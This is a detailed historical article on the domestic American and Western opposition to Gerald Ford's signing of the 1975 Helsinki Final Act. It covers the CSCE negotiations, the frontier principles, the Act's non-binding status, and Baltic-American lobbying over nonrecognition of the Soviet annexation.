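# Domestic opposition to signing the Helsinki Final Act in the United States and the West

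## The Helsinki Final Act and the American debate over détente

The Helsinki Final Act is a political declaration that the leaders of 35 states signed in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. It covers borders, military confidence-building, trade and human rights. It concluded the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), a negotiation that had begun in 1972. President Gerald Ford signed for the United States and Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, for the Soviet Union. Many Americans saw it that summer as a surrender, though historians now often credit it with helping to loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

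Leading newspapers, senators of both parties, organisations of Eastern European Americans and the exiled Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn all attacked Ford's decision to sign the Final Act. The historian Sarah Snyder's *Jerry, Don't Go* (2009), named after a Wall Street Journal editorial, cites a sample of White House mail in which 558 letters opposed the agreement and 32 supported it. The dispute was part of a larger one over détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union through negotiation. Ford had inherited that policy and its chief architect, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, from Richard Nixon in August 1974.

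### A Soviet proposal and its Western price

Moscow first proposed a European security conference on 10 February 1954. The original plan excluded the United States and Canada, which was a major reason for its rejection, according to *The Helsinki Process* (2019), a staff history from the Helsinki Commission, which Congress created to monitor the Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted a substitute for the general peace treaty that the victors never concluded after the Second World War, and they wanted it to confirm the new borders and the communist governments of the East. They also hoped to divide Western Europe from Washington and keep West Germany out of NATO.

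The proposal made no progress for fifteen years. When the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, renewed it from Budapest on 17 March 1969, relations were improving, and NATO responded cautiously. Before any conference, it required the four powers with rights in the divided city of Berlin to agree on practical improvements there. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)* (1975), an administration fact sheet dated 23 July 1975, traces this condition to December 1969. The four powers signed such an agreement on 3 September 1971, and it took effect the following June.

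The allies also wanted talks on troops. Soviet conventional forces in Europe outnumbered NATO's, and Senator Mike Mansfield regularly proposed bringing many American soldiers home. After Nixon and Brezhnev met in Moscow in May 1972, they agreed to hold both the security conference and a separate negotiation on "mutual and balanced force reductions", according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documentary record. Berlin, the other condition, became calmer, but the force talks had achieved nothing by the time Ford left office.

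According to the OSCE, the successor to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), diplomats met in Helsinki from November 1972 to June 1973 to settle the conference's agenda, which they called the Blue Book. Foreign ministers opened the CSCE on 3 July 1973. The main negotiations took place in Geneva from 18 September 1973 to 21 July 1975, and the leaders then met in Helsinki for three days to give speeches and sign the Final Act.

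The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library records that nearly every European state except Albania and Andorra took part in the conference, from the Soviet Union to Monaco and the Holy See. With the United States and Canada, there were 35 participants, and any one of them could block a decision. Arthur Hartman, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, described the drafting process to a House subcommittee on 6 May 1975, in a hearing printed as the House Committee on International Relations' *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975). Delegations submitted texts to committees, which bracketed whatever anyone opposed and recirculated the drafts until no brackets remained. Sometimes almost an entire text was in brackets. Snyder cites one count of 4,700 proposals, drafts and papers and 2,500 formal sessions. The veto gave small states unusual leverage. Malta, for example,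 insisted on a chapter about the Mediterranean and got one.

The United States played a limited part in the negotiations. Its delegation of 10 to 14 members was led by an ambassador to Czechoslovakia who travelled to Geneva for the sessions. Hartman conceded that the administration had "downplayed" the meetings and largely let the Europeans run them, and Kissinger privately thought little of the conference. Harold Russell, a State Department lawyer at the talks, found in *The Helsinki Declaration* (1976) that the American public was "largely unprepared" for the summit. Snyder suggests that years of official indifference made it harder for Ford to present the result as an achievement.

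### Three baskets and ten principles

Delegates sorted proposals by subject, at first by literally dropping them into separate baskets, and the name stuck to the three main parts of the text. (Some official papers count the arrangements for later meetings as a fourth.)

Basket one deals with security. It opens with ten principles, which the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) sets out in this order:

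1. the equality of all states as sovereigns
2. no use of force, and no threats of it
3. the inviolability of frontiers
4. respect for the territory of every state
5. settling quarrels peacefully
6. non-intervention in what other states do at home
7. human rights and basic freedoms
8. self-determination and equal rights for peoples
9. cooperation between governments
10. keeping international legal obligations in good faith

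Of the Final Act's ten principles, Moscow cared most about the third, under which states promise not to assault one another's frontiers. The West obtained a sentence under the first that allows frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement. The seventh, the longest, commits governments to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and confirms the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights. All ten have equal standing, and each has to be read in the light of the others. That rule settled little in practice, since Moscow could answer any complaint under the seventh by citing the sixth, which bars intervention in a state's internal affairs.

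The same basket includes some modest military measures. Under the main one, a state planning an exercise with more than 25,000 troops should notify the others at least 21 days ahead (Bond, 2025, *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*). States could also invite observers.

Basket two covers trade, science, technology and the environment, and caused comparatively little trouble. Basket three, which covers human contacts, information, culture and education, was the most difficult, and the United States, its allies and the neutral countries had to press to get it on the agenda. Its provisions are small and concrete. Governments agree to "favourably consider" requests to visit relatives abroad, to ease marriages between citizens of different states, to let in more foreign newspapers and to improve working conditions for foreign journalists. The signatories also agreed to meet again in 1977 to review what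 each had done.

### Why the Senate did not vote

The Final Act is a political commitment, meaning a public promise by governments that is not a treaty and is not legally binding. Its closing clauses make it ineligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, an editorial comment in a law journal, dwells on how odd it was that leaders signed sixty printed pages and declared "their determination to act in accordance with the provisions" without anyone intending a legal obligation.

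Under the American Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. But presidents do not submit non-binding instruments to the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) explains. Hartman compared the Final Act to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had not gone to the Senate either. He added that Soviet diplomats wanted the world to see a peace treaty, and handling the text like one would have helped them. Kissinger made the same point in *Impact of European Security Conference on Baltic States*, an undated memorandum to Ford, writing that formal Senate review would give the declarations a more "treaty-like status" than the administration wanted.

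Not seeking a Senate vote on the Final Act was legally sound but politically riskier. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, still uses the Final Act as its example of a document that has political or moral weight but is not an international agreement. A Senate debate would have forced the administration to argue its case months before the summit, and would have given opponents a vote they might lose. Without that vote, they had resolutions, letters and editorial pages, and nothing settled the matter. Snyder attributes part of the resistance to poor consultation with Congress.

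Congress has since narrowed the gap slightly. A 2022 law requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding instruments, but only after officials have concluded them, and the Senate still has no vote on them. Presidents continue to use such instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a memorandum with Iran from June 2026 and a multilateral understanding on military uses of artificial intelligence.

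Hartman argued that a promise no court can enforce still creates "a public standard" that others can cite against a government that breaks it. The subcommittee's chairman, Dante Fascell, did not object to the principles but told him, "I don't see how it is going to change a thing."

### The countries that still had legations

The legal status of the text mattered most to Americans from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Soviet troops occupied the three countries in June 1940, after a secret bargain between Stalin and Hitler had assigned them to Moscow. Staged elections produced parliaments that asked to join the Soviet Union. The United States refused to accept the annexation as lawful, and every later administration kept to this nonrecognition policy.

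In 1975 the United States still accredited diplomats whom the last independent Baltic governments had commissioned. According to Kissinger's memorandum, chargés d'affaires represented Latvia and Lithuania in Washington, and a consul general ran the Estonian legation in New York. But for everyday business in the Baltic republics, such as consular cases, mail and cultural exchanges, American officials dealt with the Soviet authorities who controlled the territory. Kissinger noted that Baltic Americans generally accepted this as the only way to reach anyone there.

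Practical contact with Soviet officials in the Baltic republics was hard to separate from acceptance of Soviet rule. A New York Times report of 18 May 1975, which the House Committee on International Relations printed with its hearing, described the American consul general in Leningrad visiting all three Baltic capitals. He avoided the highest party and government officials and met their deputies instead. He insisted that policy had not changed, but acknowledged that he was in effect the American ambassador to the three republics. Western diplomats there saw a drift towards de facto recognition. Kissinger thought the Soviets might be hoping that time and détente would weaken the American position.

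Nonrecognition had not freed the three Baltic countries in 35 years, but its defenders claimed smaller benefits. The Lithuanian-American Community argued in a letter to Congress that the countries' uncertain status discouraged Soviet citizens from settling there and restrained Soviet repression. It offered no figures, and the effect would be hard to measure. Because the policy consisted almost entirely of government statements, a contradictory statement could easily damage it, which is why a declaration without legal force could cause such alarm.

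### Détente in trouble

Détente was unpopular, which made the summer harder for Ford. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *A Commitment to Human Rights*, many Americans had come to see it as little more than appeasement. The public had also learned of several defeats and disappointments within a few months.

The American debate over détente first centered on trade. In January 1975 Ford signed a trade act containing the Jackson-Vanik amendment, named after Senator Henry Jackson of Washington and Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio, both Democrats. It withheld normal tariff treatment and government credits from communist countries that prevented their citizens from emigrating or charged them heavily for leaving. Soviet Jews were the main concern. Kissinger had argued that quiet diplomacy would get more people out, but Jackson wanted a public condition with a penalty. The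 Soviet government responded by refusing to bring a 1972 trade agreement into force.

The Jackson-Vanik amendment also came up in discussion of the CSCE. At the May hearing, Edward Derwinski, an Illinois Republican, asked whether the Soviets could use the principle of non-intervention to condemn the amendment as meddling. Hartman replied that nothing in the texts committed the United States to trade on terms other than those set by its own law. Jackson's supporters could still point out that basket three, unlike their amendment, attached no penalty to Soviet conduct.

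On 30 April 1975 Saigon fell to North Vietnamese forces that the Soviet Union had helped to arm. Détente had not saved an American ally, and the arms talks, its central project, had also stalled. Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, at Vladivostok in November 1974, but their negotiators could not settle how to count American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber. Snyder adds the 1973 Middle East war and the fighting in Angola, and quotes another historian who called all this a "virtual breakdown of détente" before the Helsinki signing. The signing ceremony then gave critics a specific public event to attack.

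Americans of Eastern European descent also saw a precedent for the ceremony in the Yalta conference of February 1945, where Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin discussed the future of Europe and issued a declaration promising free elections in the liberated countries. Stalin then imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe. "Yalta" became shorthand for an American president trading away other people's freedom for a Soviet signature, and American politicians called these countries the captive nations. In April 1975 a Lithuanian radio programme in New York called the Helsinki conference a "Yalta-type sell-out". In a message to the White House on 23 July, representatives of ten organisations, including Polish, Ukrainian, Slovak and Hungarian groups, said Ford's trip resembled the Yalta conference.

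The comparison with Yalta was unfair in one respect. Three men had met at Yalta while armies were still moving, whereas 35 governments had negotiated at the CSCE for two years over a division of Europe that was already thirty years old. The comparison was much harder to dismiss on the value of Soviet promises. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* suggests that Moscow accepted the human rights language as a tolerable risk because it might prove as meaningless in practice as the declaration Stalin had accepted at Yalta. Ford's critics also thought the language might prove meaningless.

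### Why Ford went

Ford had two main reasons for going to Helsinki himself. The first was allied unity. Western European governments had led the negotiation, and their leaders were going. Hartman warned that sending someone of lower rank so soon after Vietnam might suggest the United States was losing interest in Europe. The second was relations with Moscow. Brezhnev had asked for a summit and had staked his prestige on it, so staying away would have been a deliberate snub. Snyder adds that Ford also believed the West had come out ahead, mainly because of the language on peaceful change.

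By May little was left to decide. Western leaders had promised to attend the summit if the results were satisfactory, and Hartman admitted to the subcommittee that a result they accepted would "by definition be satisfactory". The time to refuse had been during the bargaining, when few Americans were paying attention.

### From April 1975 to November 1976

- **11 April 1975:** The State Department assures the House International Relations Committee in writing that nonrecognition of the Baltic annexations stands.
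- **30 April 1975:** Saigon falls.
- **6 May 1975:** Hartman defends the conference before Fascell's subcommittee.
- **30 June 1975:** The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, honours Solzhenitsyn at a banquet. Ford does not attend.
- **21 July 1975:** Negotiators in Geneva finish their work.
- **23 July 1975:** The Wall Street Journal publishes "Jerry, Don't Go".
- **25 July 1975:** Ford receives sixteen ethnic leaders and seven members of Congress at the White House.
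- **26 July 1975:** Ford leaves for Europe.
- **1 August 1975:** Thirty-five states sign the Final Act.
- **20 November 1975:** Ronald Reagan, the former governor of California, announces his challenge to Ford for the Republican nomination.
- **June 1976:** Congress creates the Helsinki Commission over the State Department's objections.
- **August 1976:** Ford narrowly defeats Reagan at the Republican convention.
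- **6 October 1976:** In a televised debate with Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate, Ford denies that the Soviet Union dominates Eastern Europe.
- **2 November 1976:** Carter wins the presidential election.
- **5–23 November 1976:** A delegation from the new commission visits 18 of the signatory states to find out how they are carrying out the Final Act, a journey that the Helsinki Commission's *Report of the Study Mission to Europe* (1976) describes.

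## Did signing ratify Soviet conquests?

Ford fairly summed up the charge against him on 25 July 1975, the day before he left for Europe. He acknowledged in *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans* (1975) that some Americans feared the conference would put a "seal of approval on the political division of Europe". The Soviet conquests included the three Baltic states and, by one count of the time, 114,000 square miles acquired from Finland, Poland, Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania. The Soviet army also kept communist governments in power across Eastern Europe.

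Critics often conflated three claims: that the text recognised Soviet borders in law, that the ceremony legitimised them politically, and that the West had given Moscow something it could use at once in exchange for vague promises. The legal claim is false. The claim about the ceremony is much stronger, and Kissinger privately agreed with it. On the bargain, critics were right that Moscow would benefit first, but they exaggerated how much the West had given up.

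### What the critics wrote

The Washington Post raised the matter early, in a 25 April editorial called "Dubcek and European Security". Alexander Dubček was the Czechoslovak leader whose reforms a Soviet-led invasion had ended in 1968. The Post complained that the status quo let the Kremlin "crack the whip as it will in East Europe" while exploiting the openness of Western Europe, and its editors asked for one good reason why a summit should formalise that. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reprints part of the editorial.

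The New York Times criticized the conference in several editorials. On 26 May, in "What Price Security?", its editors expected the West to get little except "some pious phrases, which are more likely to be honored in the breach" (quoted in a note to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*). Their main worry was that a "Helsinki gala" of Western leaders with Brezhnev might spread false euphoria about peace. In June they wrote that Moscow would immediately get the summit it wanted, which would "seem to consecrate the status quo", while the West would wait years to learn whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promises. By 21 July they had concluded that the conference "should not have happened" and that the United States should not sign.

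The Wall Street Journal published "Jerry, Don't Go" two days later. It called the agreement "purely symbolic, and the symbol is one of Soviet hegemony in Eastern Europe". The retired American diplomat Yale Richmond quotes this line in *Helsinki and Human Rights* (2014). According to Baudet, the Journal also asked whether détente had turned the president into the chief apologist for the Soviet Union. Times columnist William Safire called the coming summit a "Super Yalta".

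Reagan said of the signing, "I'm against it", and later complained that Ford's trip to Helsinki had placed "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". Senator Jackson called the Final Act "one-sided" and said presidents sometimes "ought to stay home". The historian Jussi Hanhimäki, whom Snyder cites, believes Jackson's criticism hurt Ford more than Reagan's because it was fiercer and more articulate.

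Although George Ball, under secretary of state to Kennedy and Johnson, had argued against the Vietnam War inside the Johnson administration, he called the Helsinki agreement "a defeat for the West". He accepted that nobody should start a world war over Prague, but he saw no need to "drink toasts to the division of Europe" or to bless "Germany's continued amputation".

Much of this comment came from people who had not seen the document. Russell pointed out that the public could read it only in the last week before the signing. Even so, the more careful critics did not accuse Ford of legally recognising anything. The Times wrote that the summit would "seem" to consecrate the status quo, the Journal wrote of a symbol, and Ball used the word "implicitly". The Manchester Union Leader, a conservative New Hampshire paper, was less careful and wrote of "recognition of the permanent enslavement" of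 millions. Snyder finds that many critics wrongly believed the Final Act formally recognised the annexation of the Baltic states.

### Inviolable but not immutable

Russell reproduces the draft that the Soviet delegation submitted at the opening stage in 1973. Under it, the signatories would regard "the existing frontiers in Europe as inviolable now and in the future" and make no territorial claims on one another. They would also acknowledge that peace depended on nobody encroaching on the present frontiers.

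Western governments could accept calling frontiers "inviolable" but not "immutable". Nobody may attack an inviolable frontier, but the states on either side can still agree to move it, whereas an immutable frontier could never move. Sadigbayli (2022), in *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act*, gives several reasons for the Western position. The Potsdam agreement of 1945 had left Germany's territorial questions to a final peace settlement. The West did not want to endorse the annexation of the Baltic states. Western Europeans also hoped their countries would one day form a union, which a rule against changing borders might obstruct.

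Principle III, on the inviolability of frontiers, is weaker than the Soviet draft. It covers the frontiers of every state in Europe but omits the draft's word "existing". It also replaces the draft's promise to make no territorial claims with a promise not to demand or carry out the "seizure and usurpation" of territory, so a government could still seek a border change through negotiation.

Some readers interpreted Principle III far more broadly than its drafters intended. The columnist C. L. Sulzberger thought the phrase "all frontiers" committed the United States to the Soviet side of Moscow's border dispute with China. Russell, one of the American lawyers at the talks, replied that a worse misreading was "hardly imaginable".

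Moscow still gained something from the way the text was arranged. In a 1970 United Nations declaration on friendly relations between states, respect for boundaries was one aspect of the ban on force. The Final Act made it a separate principle, which Soviet officials could quote on its own. Hartman admitted at the House Committee on International Relations hearing that they could cite the inviolability of frontiers without mentioning peaceful change, and that he saw "no sure way" of preventing this.

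Hartman explained that the sentence allowing borders to change peacefully and by agreement appears under Principle I, on sovereign equality, because the ability to change a border this way is an attribute of sovereignty.

West Germany had fought hard for the sentence on peaceful change, because without it the Final Act might have seemed to rule out German reunification. Its delegation withheld final consent to Principle III until the conference had agreed on the sentence's place and exact wording, and it attached three further conditions. At Bonn's request, the Americans also took up the wording with the Soviet Union. Hartman doubted that the Western Europeans, or possibly even the United States, would have gone to a summit if the text had declared frontiers inviolable without allowing for peaceful change.

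The clause allowing frontiers to change "by agreement" was much less useful to the Baltic states, because any change would need the consent of the Soviet Union, which had no intention of giving it. Kissinger nonetheless described the clause to Ford as a "positive development" for Baltic Americans. This reassurance was also hard to reconcile with the policy of not recognizing the annexation. If the annexation was unlawful, the three countries had never legally been inside the Soviet frontier, so they needed Soviet troops and officials to leave rather than a change to the frontier.

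In Principle IV, on territorial integrity, the signatories promised not to occupy one another's territory or acquire it by force in breach of international law, and not to recognise any such occupation or acquisition as legal. Ford cited this provision on 25 July when he assured visiting ethnic leaders that the United States had not abandoned the Baltic states.

Ford's reading of Principle IV was generous. Read literally, the principle covers how signatories would treat each other's territory from then on. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were not signatories, and the Soviet Union had annexed them 35 years earlier, in 1940, so Principle IV did not condemn the annexation. But it gave American officials a rule to cite and did not oblige them to treat the annexation as lawful.

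### Three precautions against a treaty

Even a full endorsement of Soviet borders would have had no legal force unless the text bound its signatories, and American negotiators worked to ensure that the Final Act did not. They insisted on disclaimers throughout the talks, with somewhat weaker support from Britain and West Germany. On 21 July, Clift drafted an account for the president of the three safeguards they had secured (*Memorandum From Denis Clift of the National Security Council Staff*).

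1. A clause in the Final Act rules out registration at the United Nations. Members must register all their treaties and international agreements under Article 102 of the UN Charter, so the clause implies that the Final Act is neither.
2. Finland, as host, would send the UN secretary-general a letter that the conference had approved. It would state outright that neither the Final Act nor any document mentioned in it was a treaty or international agreement.
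3. The closing sentence, in which the signatories declare their determination to act on the text, mentions its "high political importance" but no legal obligation.

The Finnish letter mattered because the other two devices, leaving the document unregistered and titling it a "final act", only implied that it was not legally binding. A state is still bound by a treaty it fails to register, and some documents called "final acts" do bind their signatories. Russell gives the example of a 1963 agreement on radio frequencies for space.

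The American delegation found one remaining ambiguity, in the section on military exercises, which said that states "will" take certain measures. It entered a statement that the United States did not regard that section as legally binding, and no other delegation objected. Kurt Waldheim, the UN secretary-general, told the leaders in Helsinki that the whole document was not binding.

Sadigbayli points to the argument that several of the principles restate duties governments already had under the UN Charter, above all the duty not to use force against another state's territory. Those duties bound the signatories whatever status the Final Act had, which makes the disclaimers look less important. But this does not help the critics of 1975, because if the ban on attacking frontiers was already law, Ford conceded nothing by repeating it. Fascell asked Hartman whether inviolability and peaceful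 change were not both already norms of international law. Hartman said he hoped so and that they could "stand repeating".

The White House's official position, given in a briefing answer of 12 June 1975 now at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, was that the documents would not alter any participant's legal position on territorial questions in Europe. The text of the Final Act supports this, but the opposite impression has lasted. On the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, Edward Lucas wrote for the think tank CEPA that the deal, "put crudely", recognised the Soviet empire's frontiers in return for unenforceable promises.

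### What West Germany had already signed

Most of the border questions that alarmed Ford's critics concerned Germany, and West Germany had largely answered them five years earlier. In August 1970 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that accepted Europe's frontiers as inviolable. The treaty named the Oder-Neisse line, which put a large part of prewar Germany inside Poland, and the border between the two German states. A treaty with Poland followed in December. Its preamble called respect for all European states "within their present frontiers" a basic condition of peace.

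The wording of the Polish treaty is closer to the Soviet draft of 1973 than to the Final Act. It refers to present frontiers, as Moscow wanted, and both of West Germany's agreements were binding treaties. West Germany had the most to lose from the postwar borders, but it had already accepted them in a stronger form by the time Ford flew to Helsinki. The United States had also recognised East Germany by then, after waiting for the two German states to settle their relations.

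When Ball objected on Germany's behalf to its "amputation," the West German government had already chosen to live with it. The government had kept open the possibility of peaceful reunification, which the sentence in Principle I protected.

Snyder considers the administration's failure to explain these treaties one of its biggest mistakes. Kissinger knew the argument and said that "the borders were legally established long ago". But few Americans understood that the Soviet Union had gained little at Helsinki that the treaties had not already given it.

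The argument has two limits. Bonn could give up German claims, but it had no power over the American position on the Baltic states. Brezhnev also spent the next several years pressing for a summit, which he would not have done if the treaties had given him everything he needed. He wanted the United States and the rest of Europe to take part as well.

### "Practically that is not true"

Kissinger had just signed a memorandum on the Baltic states when he spoke to Ford on 9 April 1975. It may have been the undated one that assured Ford his signature would not confirm Soviet control. According to the record in the Office of the Historian's note, Kissinger said it was technically true that the conference did not add much to the legal status. He added, "Practically that is not true—that is why the Soviet Union wants it." He noted that the documents contained many references to the sanctity of frontiers.

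Ford asked whether that would "raise hell with our Baltic friends". Kissinger mentioned the clause on peaceful change and added that they might not like it. Ford said the administration had to find some way to reassure them, and Kissinger suggested that Ford visit Warsaw, Bucharest and Belgrade after Helsinki.

Two days later the State Department assured Congress in writing that frontier inviolability would "not involve recognition of the forcible annexation of the Baltic States". The letter was accurate but covered only the legal question, and the secretary of state had just told the president that the practical effect was a different matter. Baltic American organisations had been campaigning for months out of much the same concern.

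Fascell reached a similar conclusion in May without access to the private conversation. He told Hartman that Europe had gone thirty years without a peace treaty and might well go another thirty, in which case Moscow needed only a set of principles it found satisfactory. Hartman had already conceded that the Soviets could not get a treaty that wrote the status quo into international law, and so wanted a conference that would at least "give some impression in that respect".

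The signing ceremony could give the impression that the West had ratified Soviet conquests, even if the text did not. Thirty-five leaders would appear together, as equals, to approve a document that promised respect for frontiers. Television viewers in Vilnius or Prague would not know that the document was ineligible for registration as a treaty under Article 102 of the UN Charter. The Wall Street Journal's editorial is strongest here because it called the agreement purely symbolic, which concedes that it had no legal force. Margaret Thatcher, the new leader of the British Conservatives, also attacked the conference in the summer of 1975.

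Defenders of the Final Act replied that the critics were strengthening the Soviet interpretation by repeating it. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, told his parliament on 25 July that the conference had not finalised the status quo, and that "what the Conference did not do by texts we should not do by words". Russell wrote afterwards that Moscow "almost totally recouped at Helsinki through the North American press" what it had failed to win in the negotiations.

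Russell's complaint is only partly fair. American editors did misdescribe the text, and a reader who trusted them would have believed that Ford had given away Eastern Europe. But Soviet officials claimed a triumph on their own account and needed little help from American newspapers such as the Charlotte Observer. The administration was also in a poor position to complain that people had misunderstood the Final Act, because it had spent two years playing down the conference and had left the public little time to read the text.

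The Final Act also protected frontiers, and most of the Soviet Union's allies wanted theirs protected, including from the Soviet Union. This counts against the claim that the ceremony legitimised Soviet domination. A promise not to assault another state's borders would, on its face, forbid another invasion like that of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In the May hearing, Hartman agreed that Romania, the most independent member of the Warsaw Pact, wanted a statement on the inviolability of borders.

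Brezhnev added to the uncertainty at the summit by saying that nobody should dictate to other peoples how to manage their internal affairs. Some listeners, including the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, thought he might be abandoning the doctrine that Moscow could intervene to keep a communist government in power, but nothing in Soviet conduct at the time supported that reading. Others took the remark as a warning to the West not to press too hard on human rights.

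Some people closer to Soviet power were unenthusiastic about the Final Act. After the signing, officials sealed the original copy in a metal vault about 20 metres beneath the Finnish state archives. TIME reported that a Romanian official thought it should have been buried 200 metres down. A Yugoslav remarked that the Final Act now had its own bomb shelter.

We can't measure how much legitimacy Moscow gained, but the benefit seems to have been short-lived. By October 1977, the West German journalist Gillessen was explaining in the Frankfurter Allgemeine why the Soviet Union had lost control of the project (*The double error about Helsinki*, 1977). In the summer of 1975, however, the critics accurately described what Moscow wanted from the summit, and Kissinger had told Ford the same thing in April.

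### The terms of the exchange

Americans tended to argue about détente as if it were a trade. The Nautilus Institute's *Editorial Perceptions of Detente* (2012) reviews newspaper editorials from Ford's presidency and finds that most of the discussion was about who had got more from the grain sales or who had won in the arms talks. It was easy to judge the Final Act in the same way.

Ford told the ethnic leaders that Western countries already did what the accords required, so they were making no new commitments. He said the communist governments were publicly promising more freedom of movement and information, which would give the world a standard for judging them.

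If Ford was right, the West's main concession was attending the summit. Critics thought this was a lot to give, because Brezhnev badly wanted it and the West could not take it back. Moscow would have its summit on 1 August, while the visas, family visits and foreign newspapers would come later, if at all. The New York Times had made this point in June. The argument holds even though the Act was not legally binding, because signing it would still give Brezhnev an immediate symbolic gain without compelling the Soviet government to issue exit visas.

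In private, the administration thought even less of the human contacts provisions than its critics did. When Ford brought up the editorial "What Price Security?", Kissinger called the newspaper's position "unconscionable", because the paper had wanted the conference a few years earlier. Yet in the same conversation, which the Office of the Historian has published, he described the draft on human contacts as "a total fraud", so abstract that only the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, could understand it. In April he had told Ford that "there is nothing in it for us", referring to the conference as a whole. When officers of the American Jewish Committee came to complain that the United States was not bargaining hard enough on human rights, Kissinger's adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt told them that the administration had its own doubts about the wisdom of the exercise.

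Ford also asked whether Soviet eagerness for the summit could help him in the strategic arms talks. Kissinger thought it was too late. He said it might have been possible a year earlier, though the Europeans would have deserted the United States, and that the right time to tie the conference to troop reductions had been three years before. So the critics who thought the West was giving away its leverage were partly right, but most of it was gone before they started writing. Hartman hoped the troop reduction talks would begin to progress once Moscow had its summit, but they did not.

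The rules on military exercises contain numbers, so they allow a rough check on who bargained better. Kissinger told Ford the Western European and Soviet positions in that same conversation, and Russell records the final terms.

| Advance notice of exercises | Western Europeans wanted | Soviet Union offered | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of Soviet territory covered | 500 km | 150 km | 250 km |
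| Number of troops that triggers notice | 12,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Days of notice | 96 | 18 | 21 |

All three results are closer to the Soviet figure, and Moscow moved by only three days on the length of notice. These results do not look like a Western victory, although opening demands are not a neutral baseline and the Europeans may have asked for far more than they expected to get.

The record is thin, but the Soviet Union did carry out this small part of the bargain, and quickly. In January 1976 it gave notice of an exercise with about 25,000 men in the Caucasus and invited observers from five countries, including NATO members Greece and Turkey. All five accepted. By the middle of that month, the NATO countries had announced four exercises of their own, and no Eastern European government had accepted an invitation to watch.

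A minority of newspapers gave more weight to the human rights language. The Los Angeles Times reported on 23 July that some people valued the declaration as a code of conduct that the Soviet Union could not ignore "without being called to account". Twenty years later, Ford recalled in a speech in Helsinki (Congressional Record, 1995) that most of the media had either ignored basket three or dismissed it as long on rhetoric and short on substance.

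Ford's best argument was that if the agreement failed completely, Europe would be "no worse off than it is now". Staying away from Helsinki would not have moved a border or freed a prisoner. Critics answered that the West might become less vigilant. The State Department shared that worry, which was one reason it had kept quiet about the conference. But Congress never ordered the large withdrawal of troops from Europe that both feared. On the evidence available in 1975, the West had made a poor trade but had not given up very much.

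### The Baltic states until 1991

The United States did not end or weaken its policy of nonrecognition of the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states after Ford signed the Final Act on 1 August 1975, which counts against the legal claim that his signature recognised the annexation. In October 1976 the White House (1976) was still distributing Ford's statement of 25 July 1975 as its policy on Eastern Europe, along with messages he had sent that year to Latvian and Lithuanian Americans. Later administrations also maintained nonrecognition, and the Baltic legations stayed open.

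Lithuania declared its independence restored in March 1990. Estonia and Latvia declared full independence in August 1991, during the failed coup in Moscow. On 2 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States was ready to establish diplomatic relations with all three, and the Soviet government recognized their independence four days later. The United States could treat them as countries emerging from an occupation because in 51 years it had never recognized their annexation by the Soviet Union.

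The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Helsinki Accords* counts Baltic independence among the results of the agreement. That gives the agreement too much credit for the Soviet collapse. It is safer to conclude that signing did not prevent independence or weaken the American legal position in any way that mattered when the Baltic states became independent.

The Final Act allowed peaceful border changes, and more of them followed than almost anyone had expected. Fascell had told Hartman in 1975 that "once a border is established, it is established", and that he could not see any change coming without armed conflict. In October 1990 the two German states united by agreement, which removed the border between them. The three Baltic countries also regained their independence without a war, though Soviet troops killed civilians in Vilnius in January 1991.

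## Baltic and Eastern European organisations and Ford's attempt to reassure them

The Chicago Tribune counted two million Americans with roots in Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania in 1975, less than one per cent of the population. Their organisations never came close to stopping Ford's trip, but between February and July they obtained two meetings with the president and a written assurance from the State Department, and persuaded 89 representatives and ten senators to sponsor resolutions on their behalf. Ford agreed with them about nonrecognition and said so at both meetings. After each meeting, his foreign policy advisers tried to tone down his assurance to avoid offending Moscow, and the organisations found out both times.

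### The main organisations

The Joint Baltic American Committee, based in Rockville, Maryland, near Washington, did much of the work in Congress. Three national bodies, one for each Baltic country, founded it in 1961, according to WordDisk's *Joint Baltic American National Committee*. One was the Lithuanian American Council, which dated from 1940, the year of the Soviet annexation. Its president, Kazys Bobelis, a physician from East Dundee, Illinois, led the letter-writing campaign of 1975.

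The Baltic World Conference was an international organisation whose three members, according to the Helsinki Commission's *Baltic Tribunal Against the Soviet Union* (1985), were the Supreme Committee for Liberation of Lithuania, the World Federation of Free Latvians and the Estonian World Council. Kęstutis Valiūnas, who chaired the Lithuanian committee, was a businessman with shares in trading companies and coal mines, and émigré newspapers reported that he paid for his own lobbying trips. According to Banionis's *VLIK’as Lietuvos išlaisvinimo misijoje 1966–1978 metais*, on the eve of the summit Valiūnas was urging Western democracies, on behalf of both the committee and the Conference, to keep treating the three Baltic states as unlawfully annexed.

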